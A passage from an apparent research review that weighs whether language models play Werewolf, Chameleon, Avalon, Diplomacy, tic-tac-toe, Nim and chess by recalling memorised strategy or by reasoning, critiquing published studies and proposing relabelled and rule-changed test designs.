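Other studies start with the models' behaviour instead of their knowledge. The broadest, *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ran a tournament of 22 social games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, bargaining, bluffing with dice and six games with hidden roles, one of which was Werewolf. The ten models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. All ten are well behind the best models of late 2026. Every model played every role against all the others, and in the hidden-role games a single model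 filled all the seats on a team.

Models showed a striking failure in Chameleon, one of the hidden-role games. All the players except the Chameleon are Citizens, who know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, then everyone discusses who seems not to know the word, and they vote. Because a Chameleon who is caught can still guess the word, the Citizens have to prove to each other that they know it without giving it away.

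Five of the ten models sometimes gave the secret word itself as their clue. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, did so in every game, and in one game all four of its Citizens gave the secret word, "sleet", as their clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did this, but during the discussion GPT-5-mini named the word in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout" as clues to "rugby", and then one of them explained that all four clues pointed to rugby. These leaks helped the Chameleon. When caught, it guessed the word 63% of the time if somebody had named it, compared with 15% otherwise.

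Experienced Chameleon players defend their clues without saying the secret word, so a model that had learned good play should have avoided this leak. A model that reasoned about who was listening should have avoided it too. The leak is therefore a failure of both recall and reasoning. The models seemed instead to follow the ordinary conversational habit of giving a full justification when someone asks for one.

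Another possible explanation is that some of the models misunderstood the set-up. The rules listed the Chameleon as a participant in the discussion, and its messages appeared in the transcript, but He, Zhou and Sap did not warn the Citizens in the prompt that the Chameleon could read their messages. Adding a one-sentence warning would test this. If the leaks stopped, the models would have lacked information more than the ability to keep a secret.

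The careful clues are harder to interpret than the careless discussion. "Don't make your clue too obvious" is basic advice for Chameleon, but it also follows directly from the rules, so a model could have either recalled it or worked it out.

### Votes and ratings

As Villagers in Werewolf, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast 77% and 76% of their daytime votes for a Werewolf, compared with the 43% expected from random voting. Their accuracy improved from the first day to the second, as they gained more inspection results and earlier votes to draw on. Players would improve in this way whether they weighed the evidence or followed a memorised rule such as "vote for whomever the Seer accuses", since the Seer has more to report on the second day. The four smallest models did no better than chance, and Qwen3-1.7B voted for a Werewolf only 16% of the time.

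Models that played one side well did not always play the other well. In Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based, players send teams on missions that hidden Spies try to sabotage. GPT-5-mini had the highest loyal-side rating of the ten models, 1,296 Elo points, largely because it kept Spies off the teams it proposed. As a Spy, it ranked in the middle, at 1,076. Qwen2.5-3B was nearly as good a Spy, at 1,050, but was by far the worst loyal player, at 603.

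A model can get a top score in a bluffing game without much reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B finished last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to get contraband past a sheriff and can offer bribes. About 85% of the bags that came with a bribe contained contraband, and Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of them. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o accepted the bribe more often. On average, a bribe did pay the sheriff more gold than an inspection, 3.96 pieces against 3.16, but a smuggler who got through gained about five pieces relative to the sheriff, and the richest player wins. A simple habit of inspecting bribed bags therefore worked better than a calculation that counted only the sheriff's own gold. Nobody has suggested that Qwen3-1.7B learned this habit from a guide.

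He, Zhou and Sap also compared the ratings with scores on written tests. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Written test | What it measures | Correlation with hidden-role rating |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 0.81 |
| GPQA | General knowledge and reasoning | 0.76 |
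| ToMBench | Theory of mind | 0.90 |
| FANToM | Theory of mind | 0.87 |
| PrivacyLens | Judging when to withhold information | 0.32 |
| ConfAIde | Judging when to withhold information | 0.09 |

The correlations at the top of this table are too uncertain to prove that models win hidden-role games by working out what others think. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95, so the lead of theory of mind over general knowledge could be chance. The models also vary enormously in size, and larger models tend to do better at everything on the list and remember more of what they have read. A tournament between models that recalled all their tactics could therefore produce much the same table as one between models that reasoned out every move.

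Secret-keeping followed a somewhat different pattern. The researchers measured how often models kept the secret word out of their clues in Chameleon, and how often they kept a shared location out of the discussion in Spyfall, where a Spy tries to find out where everyone else is. These measures correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with the two general tests. This is mild evidence for a separate social skill, because secret-keeping that relied on knowledge of the games might correlate more closely with tests that reward recall. It does not rule out strategy contamination, since MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects rather than party games.

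*InMind* tested whether 11 models could pick up an individual player's way of reasoning from recorded games of Avalon and apply it. Most of them, including GPT-4o, relied on the surface wording of what players said and missed the strategic intention behind it. A model that had learned how Avalon players talk without learning why would do this, but so would a model that had never encountered Avalon and was bad at reading people.

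### Lies and suspicion in Werewolf

Agarwal and colleagues tracked individual statements through 100 games of Werewolf. The Werewolves won 70 games, the Villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The Villagers won most of Game Arena's pilot games, which used the same roles. A Werewolf's success depends heavily on its opponents and the rules, so the 70% win rate may reflect weak Villagers as much as skilled lying.

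The listeners were weak at detecting deception. Their judgements of whether a statement was deceptive agreed with the speaker's own label 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. According to the detailed results, speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive. If that share also held for the statements behind the 52% figure, a listener who called every statement deceptive would have done better.

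That "if" is necessary because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, but the detailed results report 324. At the average of 32.4 statements per game, 100 games would produce 3,240 statements, so the detailed results may cover only ten games. The breakdown by role is therefore best treated as a source of ideas.

Listeners flagged the Seer's statements as deceptive 62% of the time, compared with 60% for the Werewolves and 50% for plain Villagers, who have nothing to hold back. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57% before the Seer revealed any findings and 49% afterwards. The researchers explain that a Seer who is still gathering evidence holds back and hedges, which the others take for guilt.

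Recall could account for this, as "watch the players who dodge questions" is common advice among Werewolf players. But it is also a reasonable inference, because evasiveness is ambiguous until the Seer speaks. A rule variant that forbids all players to discuss their roles on the first day could distinguish recall from reasoning. A player who reasons would stop treating silence about roles as a sign of guilt, while one who relies on the usual advice might not.

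### Models compared with people

The limited evidence doesn't show that people easily see through the models, as they might if the models relied mainly on stock phrases. Du and Zhang recruited eight students who knew Werewolf well, and each played five games with six copies of GLM-3. The students trusted a GLM-3 Sheriff more than other copies of GLM-3 had, with a ratio of 1.34 against 1.05. But they were less willing to follow it. The Sheriff's summary swayed 8.3% of the human players' votes, compared with 12.6% among the models.

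A model could learn from transcripts how to sound like a dependable Sheriff, but changing a particular person's mind takes an argument that answers that person's doubts. The result would fit a model that was better at the first than the second. Du and Zhang report that GLM-3 had difficulty with players who reasoned more strictly, and the students complained that it made things up. However, this was one model from several years ago in 40 games, and the comparison is between people's trust ratings and ratings that a language model produced on request, which may not mean the same thing.

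In Kao's comparison of Mafia games, a second model found GPT-4o's mafia harder to pick out than human mafia, but every player in the GPT-4o games was a copy of the same model. The mafia and the townspeople shared the same vocabulary, manner and sentence structure, so a mafia player blended in without doing anything clever. Human players differ from each other, and a nervous one stands out. GPT-4o might also have recalled how innocent players talk, or worked out what the others would find reassuring. Seating a single GPT-4o mafia player among human townspeople would remove the advantage of sounding like everyone else, but it would not rule out the other two explanations.

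The best-known comparison between a model and people at negotiating in Diplomacy is Cicero's. Cicero was trained on records of human games, so its success against people cannot show how well a model would negotiate without such training. Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models, but only against other models.

Matches against people also make it hard to tell recall from reasoning, and playing more games would not help, because the people learned from the same forums and guides that the models may have trained on. When a model makes the same promises as an experienced Diplomacy player and breaks them at the same moment, it may be repeating what such players have written. It may equally have worked out that the promises had served their purpose, which is presumably how the players arrived at their advice.

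## The same game in different words

Researchers can learn more about recall by changing the game than by watching more matches of it. The simplest change is to replace the game's words but keep its rules. Researchers can then check whether the model plays worse.

### What a fair comparison needs

A lower score after relabelling does not prove recall, because an unfamiliar description can make a game harder for anybody. Researchers therefore need a reference player with no memory of the game, whose own drop shows how much harder the new wording is. Only the part of the model's drop that the reference player does not share counts as evidence of recall:

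Recall effect = (model on known − model on altered) − (reference on known − reference on altered)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model wins 60% of its games as a Werewolf under the usual description, but 48% when the same rules describe embezzlers hiding among the staff of a bank. People who have never heard of Werewolf win 40% of their games with the first description and 33% with the second. The model has lost 12 percentage points and the newcomers have lost 7, so the recall effect is:

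(60 − 48) − (40 − 33) = 12 − 7 = 5 points

Without the newcomers, a researcher would have put all 12 points down to recall.

The remaining 5 points could still be due to chance, because the formula combines four win rates, each with sampling error. With 400 games per rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 15 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 3 points would take about 4,000 games per rate. Language models can play that many games, but human newcomers are harder to find because each person is new to Werewolf for only one match.

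A search program would be easier to obtain, but it doesn't use the written description, so it plays equally well in every wording. Subtracting its change in score, which is zero, would not correct the tested model's result. A language model trained on text with every mention of the game removed would be a better reference player, but training it would be expensive.

### Tic-tac-toe as arithmetic

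The most detailed relabelling experiment uses tic-tac-toe, which involves no lying and no hidden information, so it provides only indirect evidence about deception games. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) asked why language models still make mistakes in such a simple game. One possibility was that the models misremember positions from their training data.

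Nine models each played 100 games of every version against a program that plays perfectly, and moved first in half of them. A model's score is the share of its moves that a perfect player could have made, excluding positions where every legal move is equally good.

The mildest disguise drops the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W. In the next one, the players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is still tic-tac-toe, because the nine numbers fit into a grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

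| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Claiming 5 is the same as taking the centre, and a player who holds 2 and 5 threatens to complete a diagonal with 8. A third version adds 5 to every number, so players choose from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30. The last version turns the sum-to-15 game into a story in which two players take turns claiming jump lengths from 1 to 9, and each wants to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

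Rada and Lisý also searched summaries of the models' reasoning for the name "tic-tac-toe". The brackets in this table show how often they found it:

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.880 | 0.888 (93%) | 0.785 (42%) | 0.844 (48%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.956 | 0.991 (92%) | 0.991 (26%) | 0.703 (19%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.901 | 0.901 (95%) | 0.779 (54%) | 0.835 (74%) |
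| GPT-5 mini | 0.922 | 0.967 (59%) | 0.971 (58%) | 0.953 (86%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.995 | 1.000 (83%) | 0.995 (41%) | 1.000 (76%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.949 | 1.000 (100%) | 0.986 (63%) | 0.721 (44%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.981 | 1.000 (58%) | 0.995 (44%) | 0.991 (71%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 (99%) | 1.000 (83%) | 1.000 (98%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.957 | 1.000 (91%) | 0.937 (28%) | 0.959 (76%) |

Dropping the name and changing the symbols (not shown in the table) lowered no model's performance by more than 1.4 percentage points. Seven of the nine models played the sum-to-15 game better than ordinary tic-tac-toe, and the other two played both equally well.

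The models differed on the harder disguises. When the target was 30, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept its score of 0.991, while GPT-OSS fell to 0.779. On the river story, GPT-OSS rose to 0.835, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell to 0.703 and Qwen 3.5 scored almost as low.

Across the versions, five models never fell more than about two points below their ordinary score. Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged, which is fair for those five but understates the drop in the others. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made a bad move about 4% of the time in ordinary tic-tac-toe and about 30% of the time in the river story.

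### When a model sees through the disguise

A model that recognises the numbers as a tic-tac-toe grid can translate the position back and use what it remembers, so a steady score no longer shows that it is reasoning. With only the name and symbols changed, six of the nine models named tic-tac-toe in more than 80% of the summaries. The true recognition rates may be higher, because a model can recognise a game without mentioning it.

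Another weakness of the sum-to-15 version is that it is based on the magic square, a well-known puzzle that the models had probably seen in training. Rada and Lisý suggest that this is why the models played it so well. Sums may also be easier for models to track in text than lines on a board.

The best evidence against recall comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It scored 0.991 in both number games, though it named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its summaries of one and only 26% of its summaries of the other. Unless it often recognised the second game without naming it, it did not need to recognise the game to play it well.

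Rada and Lisý also argue that if faulty memories of tic-tac-toe caused the models' mistakes, models should play even worse when they fail to recognise the game. The opposite prediction seems at least as reasonable, since a model that doesn't recognise tic-tac-toe has no bad memories of it to follow. They also write that on the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's play fell far less steeply than its recognition. That is true if the comparison starts from the mildest disguise, but between the sum-to-30 game and the river story, its recognition fell by 7 points and its score by 29. Something other than lost recognition must have made the river story harder for it.

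Among the other models, however, those that named tic-tac-toe least often on the river story tended to fall furthest below their ordinary scores. Rada and Lisý do not calculate a correlation, but their figures give one of 0.86 between how often a model named the game and how well it kept up its ordinary score. That correlation comes mostly from two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, and the same calculation for the sum-to-30 game gives 0.06. Recall could explain the river pattern, because a model that recognises the game can use what it remembers. Comprehension could also explain it, because a model that has understood the story properly is more likely both to notice the resemblance and to play well.

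The two researchers accept that their disguises "do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall". They still conclude that the models do not rely purely on memorised surface forms, and that weak reasoning during play is a bigger problem than faulty memory. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second needs a reference player, such as a newcomer to tic-tac-toe. The experiment did not have one, so we can't compare the 12 points GPT-OSS lost on the sum-to-30 game with what a newcomer would have lost.

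Even when a model's score held up, the model often wrote more before each move. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same in ordinary tic-tac-toe and the river story, but it wrote about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) per move in the first and about 3,600 in the second. It may have been reasoning from scratch or translating the river back into a grid. Either way, its score might have dropped if the test had limited how much it could write, and the drop could have been mistaken for evidence of recall.

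### Nim and the problem of short advice

Rada and Lisý also disguised Nim, and their results show why relabelling is a weak test for strategy contamination in particular. Their version starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones. Players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone loses.

The rule for nearly every position is to write each pile in binary and leave the opponent with an even number of 1s in every column. The rule changes only at the end, when no pile has more than one stone. The starting piles are 001, 011, 101 and 111, which have two 1s in the first column, two in the second and four in the third. All three counts are even, so the player who moves first loses against perfect play.

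In the disguised versions, players dimmed light bulbs, helped characters escape from a grid, or added stones to the piles up to a fixed limit. The models had the most trouble with adding stones, where GPT-OSS fell from 0.980 to 0.917 but every other model stayed above 0.95. All nine models named Nim in more than 70% of the summaries for that version.

A model that recognises Nim needs to recall only one rule, which works as well for light bulbs as for stones. Much of the advice about Werewolf is also short. A model that has learned when a Seer should speak up could apply that advice to a bank's internal auditor once it recognised that the roles were similar.

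### Following rules without familiar words

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, removed familiar vocabulary much more thoroughly. They gave each model the complete rules of a game in a formal logic language and a list of five moves, and asked it to write out the exact position that resulted. A program worked out the correct answers from the same rules. Because the models did not have to play well, the task is indirect evidence about strategy, but a player who reasons from the rules must at least be able to do it.

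The researchers used 35 games, including chess, checkers and Connect Four, and rewrote each one in three ways. The word "cell", for example, became "term12" in one version, "openvessel" in another and "AoinIj6" in the third. The structure of the rules stayed the same. These are the shares of answers that were exactly right:

| Wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
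| Original names | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Random strings | 64% | 41% | 8% | 6% |
| Numbered terms | 58% | 43% | 8% | 1% |
| Dictionary words | 52% | 31% | 1% | 0% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild and infer that the models did not need to have seen similar game descriptions in training. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this. Its drop with random strings was not statistically significant, although a test on 35 games could easily miss a real nine-point drop. The loss was not mild for GPT-OSS, which lost four-fifths of its correct answers.

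That collapse could come from lost recall or from the difficulty of tracking dozens of meaningless names. If recall were responsible, models should lose most on famous games, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least, lost most on the much less documented beatMania, where it fell from 100% to 20% with random strings. It fell from 65% to 55% on chess and from 75% to 65% on Othello, stayed at 100% on Connect Four, and rose from 65% to 95% on checkers. With only about 20 trials per game, the individual figures are rough, but they don't suggest that it was relying on its knowledge of chess.

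Gemini 2.5 Pro did another 12 points worse with dictionary words than with random strings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did another 10 points worse. Recall of the familiar wording cannot explain this gap, because neither version contains the original vocabulary. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' everyday meanings conflicted with their roles in the game.

A relabelled Werewolf would probably have the same problem, because players need words they can use in conversation. If the Seer becomes a bank auditor, a model may reason as if account records existed or players could call the police. Researchers could estimate the size of these effects by using two or three different settings. If a model's score differed as much between a bank version and a ship version as between the bank version and the original, its lower score in the bank version would be weak evidence of recall.

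Confusion over the new words may build up during a long match. When numbered terms replaced the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9 points after one move and 18 after ten. A relabelled Werewolf match would involve many more statements and votes than that.

Meaningful names can also mislead a model. The published rules of a trading game called farmers omit two rules that a reader would expect, which make a player who acquires one kind of goods lose any other kind they hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when the researchers asked about mistakes in the rules, but when working out positions, the models acted as if the missing rules were there. Relabelling might help here by removing the words that prompted the wrong expectation.

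### Labels that cause their own mistakes

In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) had a problem with labels in a game they had written themselves. The player is locked in a vault and has to open every door within a limited number of actions. It can search for the keys one by one, or work out which two objects combine to make a machine that produces them. Models know from games such as Minecraft which objects tend to combine, so the researchers gave the objects new random names in every game.

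Claude Opus played 40 games with each of three kinds of name. Pronounceable nonsense words such as "mifkand" led the model to invent details of a fantasy game. In one case it made up a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", then a "rollback ward" and a "rune-sphere" that could reset the vault. It sometimes wrote its own victory messages, but it still solved 24 of the 40 games.

Random strings such as "5GOSZE6r" produced no fantasies, but the model solved none of the 40 games. It forgot what it was holding and tried to use objects that weren't there. With single letters it solved 26 games and made neither kind of mistake, so the researchers used letters from then on. The difference between 24 games solved with nonsense words and 26 with letters is too small to mean anything, but the transcripts with nonsense words contained invented rules and those with letters did not.

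Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues' results show that labels alone can make the difference between solving most games and solving none. The researchers did not run a version with ordinary words such as "door" and "key", so the results cannot show how much any of these labels lowered the score compared with familiar ones. If a model's score fell to zero when a famous game was relabelled with random strings, that would not prove the model had been relying entirely on recall, because the score was also zero in the vault game, which had no earlier players to learn from.

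Random strings harmed Gemini 2.5 Pro less than any other disguise in the rule-following test. This seems to contradict the vault result, but the tasks differ. In the rule-following test, a model wrote a single answer with the full rules in front of it. In the vault, Claude Opus had to copy the strings correctly turn after turn while remembering what it had picked up. Werewolf is more like the vault, because players refer to each other and to their roles throughout the match.

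Labels can also keep a model from recognizing its own role. In the party game Undercover, every player receives the same secret word except the undercover player, who receives a different one. Nobody is told who is undercover, so the players have to work it out from each other's descriptions. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) gives an example in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 held the word "milk" while the others seemed to be describing soy milk. The model suspected that it was undercover, but then concluded that its word must really be "soymilk" and that the system had made an error. When the researchers renamed the role "the Different One", the model identified its role straight away.

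The researchers attribute the confusion to the negative associations of "undercover". They give samples of the model's reasoning but do not count how often the confusion occurred. If it is common, a model could score higher on a relabelled game than on the original for a reason unrelated to recall. "Werewolf" and "traitor" also have negative associations, and a model that is slow to accept such a role will start deceiving late.

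### Deception games under other names

The clearest attempt to prevent recall by relabelling a deception game is in *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game*. Kim, Seo and Kim (2024) renamed Spyfall "SpyGame" because they were concerned that models might use rules and hints memorised in training instead of reasoning about what the other players said.

SpyGame has one spy and six citizens. The citizens all know a secret location, such as a school, and question each other about it. The spy tries to work out the location without drawing suspicion. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 as the spy, against citizens played by either GPT-4 or Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most successful spy, winning 81% of its games against GPT-4 citizens and 90% against Llama 2 citizens.

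Kim and colleagues never had the models play under the name Spyfall, so their results cannot show whether the new name made any difference. They also replaced the original time limit with a limit on turns. A fair comparison would use the turn limit in both versions, change only the name, and include more games. Each pairing of spy and citizens played 21 games, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's 81% runs from about 60% to 92%, and only a very large effect would have been detectable.

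The new name did little to hide the original game. The game still had a spy, a secret location and rounds of questions, and seven of its locations came from the original. Most of the models that played tic-tac-toe without its name recognised it nearly every time. The models in SpyGame were older and weaker, but the word "spy" was a much stronger clue than anything in the disguised tic-tac-toe.

The citizens often played as if they had no useful advice to recall. In 125 of their 729 statements, they named the secret location outright. One Llama 2 citizen asked another player about "the maximum speed of an airplane" when the location was an airplane. Kim and colleagues suspect that the models lacked the common sense to see that the spy was listening. Later models failed in the same way in Chameleon. The citizens' game had been renamed, but without games under the old name, there is no way to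 tell whether the renaming caused the failure.

*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) moved Diplomacy to China's Warring States period, with seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each ruling a state. This version changes the map and rules as well as the words. The map has 27 supply centres instead of 34, and a player can win with 14 of them or by holding the most after 20 rounds. The rules for retreats and for building armies are simpler. A difference in play between this game and standard Diplomacy could come from any of these changes, some of which may alter what good play is.

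The Chinese setting also introduces material that a model could recall. The researchers based each ruler's personality on historical and philosophical texts, and the real period ended when the state of Qin conquered the others. A model that attacked early as Qin might be following that history instead of reasoning from its position on the map.

*Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama-2-13B could all recall information about Avalon when asked. A relabelled version of the game would have to replace distinctive role names such as Merlin, a good player who secretly knows who the evil players are. Testers would also need to check at the end whether the model had recognised the role anyway, since the description alone might be enough to identify it.

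No published study seems to have tested Werewolf, Avalon or Diplomacy in both familiar and unfamiliar words with the same rules and a reference player. LieCraft varies the story around a fixed set of rules, but its game was new, so the themes do not disguise a familiar one.

### What a relabelled Werewolf would have to solve

Such a study would be harder to interpret than the tic-tac-toe experiment. The perfect tic-tac-toe program plays equally well in every version, so any change in the model's score has to come from the model. In Werewolf, the opponents are usually models too. If the new wording makes the Werewolves worse at lying and the Villagers worse at spotting lies, the two effects could cancel out and leave the win rate unchanged.

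One solution would be to disguise the game for the tested player only. The other seven would then play ordinary Werewolf in both conditions. In the disguised condition, a program would change "Werewolf" to "embezzler" in every message the tested player receives and back again in every message it sends. The program would also have to catch less obvious clues, such as a Villager remarking that somebody's vote "smells of wolf".

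The test would also have to separate skill from willingness, since rewording the game may make a model more reluctant to lie. Researchers could count the false statements a model makes in each version and measure how often the other players believe them. If the model lied just as often in the new version but the others believed it less, the rewording would have hurt its skill. If it lied less often and the others believed it as much as before, reluctance would be the more likely cause of any drop in performance.

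Finally, the researchers would have to ask the model after each match whether the game reminded it of another one. It would be safer to report the "yes" and "no" matches separately than to discard the "yes" matches, because the models that recognise a disguised game may also be the ones that understood its rules best. Discarding their matches would then leave the weaker players and make the disguise look more damaging than it was. It would also be safer to make the same comparison for the reference players, since some of them may have played Werewolf after all.

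## Familiar games with changed rules or rare positions

A model that recognises a relabelled game can still play it from memory, because the good moves haven't changed. A rule change can prevent this. The most informative changes make the standard advice fail, because researchers can then predict the mistake that a model relying on recall will make. If the advice still works under the new rule, a good move could come from either recall or reasoning.

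### A Seer who is usually wrong

In a variant invented here for illustration, eight people play Werewolf, two of them as Werewolves, and all the players know that the Seer's result is wrong 80% of the time. The Seer inspects one of the other seven players at random, and the result is "Werewolf". The usual advice is to accuse that player in the morning.

Before the inspection, the target had a 2/7 chance of being a Werewolf. A real Werewolf produces the result "Werewolf" 20% of the time, and an innocent player produces it 80% of the time. The chance that the target is a Werewolf is therefore:

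(2/7 × 0.2) ÷ (2/7 × 0.2 + 5/7 × 0.8) = 0.4 ÷ 4.4 = 1/11

That is about 9%, compared with about 32% for each of the other six players, so the Seer would do better to accuse anyone else. The result "not a Werewolf" is the incriminating one:

(2/7 × 0.8) ÷ (2/7 × 0.8 + 5/7 × 0.2) = 1.6 ÷ 2.6 = 8/13, or about 62%

If another player dies overnight, the 1 in 11 becomes 1 in 9, but the usual accusation is still a mistake.

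A model that makes this accusation may be following the advice, but it may also have missed the rule or got the probability wrong. Researchers could check by asking it outside the match what the result means. If it answers correctly but then accuses the wrong player during play, it is most likely following the advice out of habit.

The variant also changes how to lie. In ordinary Werewolf, a Werewolf posing as the Seer can get an innocent player exiled by reporting the result "Werewolf". In the variant, that report would help clear the victim, so the Werewolf should report "not a Werewolf". Ordinary guides don't recommend this, so a model that does it has probably worked it out. But the new lie works only on listeners who have understood the rule. A Werewolf that expects the others to play from habit might reasonably choose the ordinary lie, so researchers would need to control how the listeners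 respond and tell the Werewolf what to expect.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) applied the same idea to riddles, altering them so that the usual inventive kind of answer no longer worked. All nine models tested did worse on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least, and it usually switched to the right kind of reasoning, but each of the other models kept looking for an inventive answer on more than a third of the altered riddles. Their continued search for inventive answers is better evidence of habit than the drop in accuracy is.

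### Chess positions that nobody has studied

Researchers can also keep the rules and change the position. Chess has large databases that show how often a position has come up. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker used such a database to grade positions by how likely a model was to have seen them in training. Chess involves no lying or hidden information, so it provides only indirect evidence about deception games.

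The positions came in three sets of 500: well-known, unrecorded and scrambled. Each well-known position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. The unrecorded positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none of them was in the database. For the scrambled positions, a program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

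Each model had to name the best move. The researchers scored its answer by centipawn loss, which is how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, according to the chess program Stockfish. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that score. The GPT rows in this table combine the averages and percentage changes that they report:

| Model | Well-known | Unrecorded | Scrambled |
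|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 584 | 852 | 987 |
| GPT-4o | 171 | 552 | 898 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. Newer GPT models improved mainly in well-known positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in well-known positions, 11% in unrecorded ones and 6% in scrambled ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5 at similar settings, but their play also worsened as the positions became less familiar.

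Illegal moves also became more common. Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of well-known positions, 8% of unrecorded positions and 52% of scrambled positions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2%, 17% and 72%. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a player who has learned them should not forget them on an unusual board.

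They accept that unfamiliar positions may also be harder to play well. This difficulty probably also explains some of the illegal moves. A scrambled position can leave the player to move in check, which makes most of their usual moves illegal, and checks must be rarer in popular openings. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning both proposed moves that ignored a check.

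Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, provides a partial check on how difficult the positions are. Its average loss rose from 4 in well-known positions to 54 in scrambled ones, although it had never trained on human games. That rise is small compared with the language models' losses. But Leela is strong enough to cope with difficulties that would defeat a weaker player, and scrambled boards would have been unfamiliar to it too. It is therefore not the reference player that the comparison formula for relabelled games requires.

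The low reasoning settings also affect the results. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss in scrambled positions fell from 846 to 299 centipawns per move. Pleiss and colleagues stress that this was 25 times its loss in well-known positions, up from 16 times, and suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But the ratio grew largely because GPT-5 had almost stopped making mistakes in the well-known positions. Reasoning reduced its loss by about 40 centipawns per move in those positions and by almost 550 in scrambled ones, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

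The researchers' 1,024-token limit on answers also put Claude Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage. In 40% of the scrambled positions, it started writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked only for a move and a short explanation, and ran out of space. Excluding those answers, its rate of illegal moves was 54%.

Models can do much better when they are given the rules and only need to apply them. In the rule-following test by Świechowski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the exact position after a single move in 96% of trials across all games and in 85% of trials for chess. The test didn't involve choosing a move, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older model from the same family as Gemini 3 Flash. Still, the result suggests that models propose illegal moves on strange boards more because of how they pick moves than because they can't follow rules.

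### New positions of a familiar kind

A new position can still resemble ones a model has trained on. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a tiny language model, KinGPT, on 13.3 million chess puzzles and their solutions. None of the test positions was in the training data, so there was no item contamination, but KinGPT still found a correct move in 82% of them. ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times larger that had trained on chess games and websites, found one in 28%. Tang attributes KinGPT's success to pattern-matching, since it was trained only on puzzles.

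A second version of KinGPT, trained on positions from a chess engine's games instead of puzzles, found a correct move only 2% of the time, and only 28% of its answers were legal moves. Tang concludes from this that the kind of training position matters. It may well matter, but the second version was also trained on about 240 times fewer positions, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

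In Game Arena's second chess contest, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues assigned the openings instead of letting the models choose their favourite, the Sicilian Defence. The ranking of the 11 models changed only at the top, where Gemini 3 Flash Preview overtook Gemini 3 Pro Preview by ten Elo points, far too few to be meaningful. GPT-5.2 fell from 933 points to 889, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 236 to 252.

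The result shows that the models' ranking did not depend on one favourite opening. It is weaker evidence about recall in general, because the assigned openings were the most popular on the chess site Lichess and each side had made only one move, so the models had probably read a great deal about all of them. A contest that started from Pleiss and colleagues' unrecorded positions would be a much tougher test.

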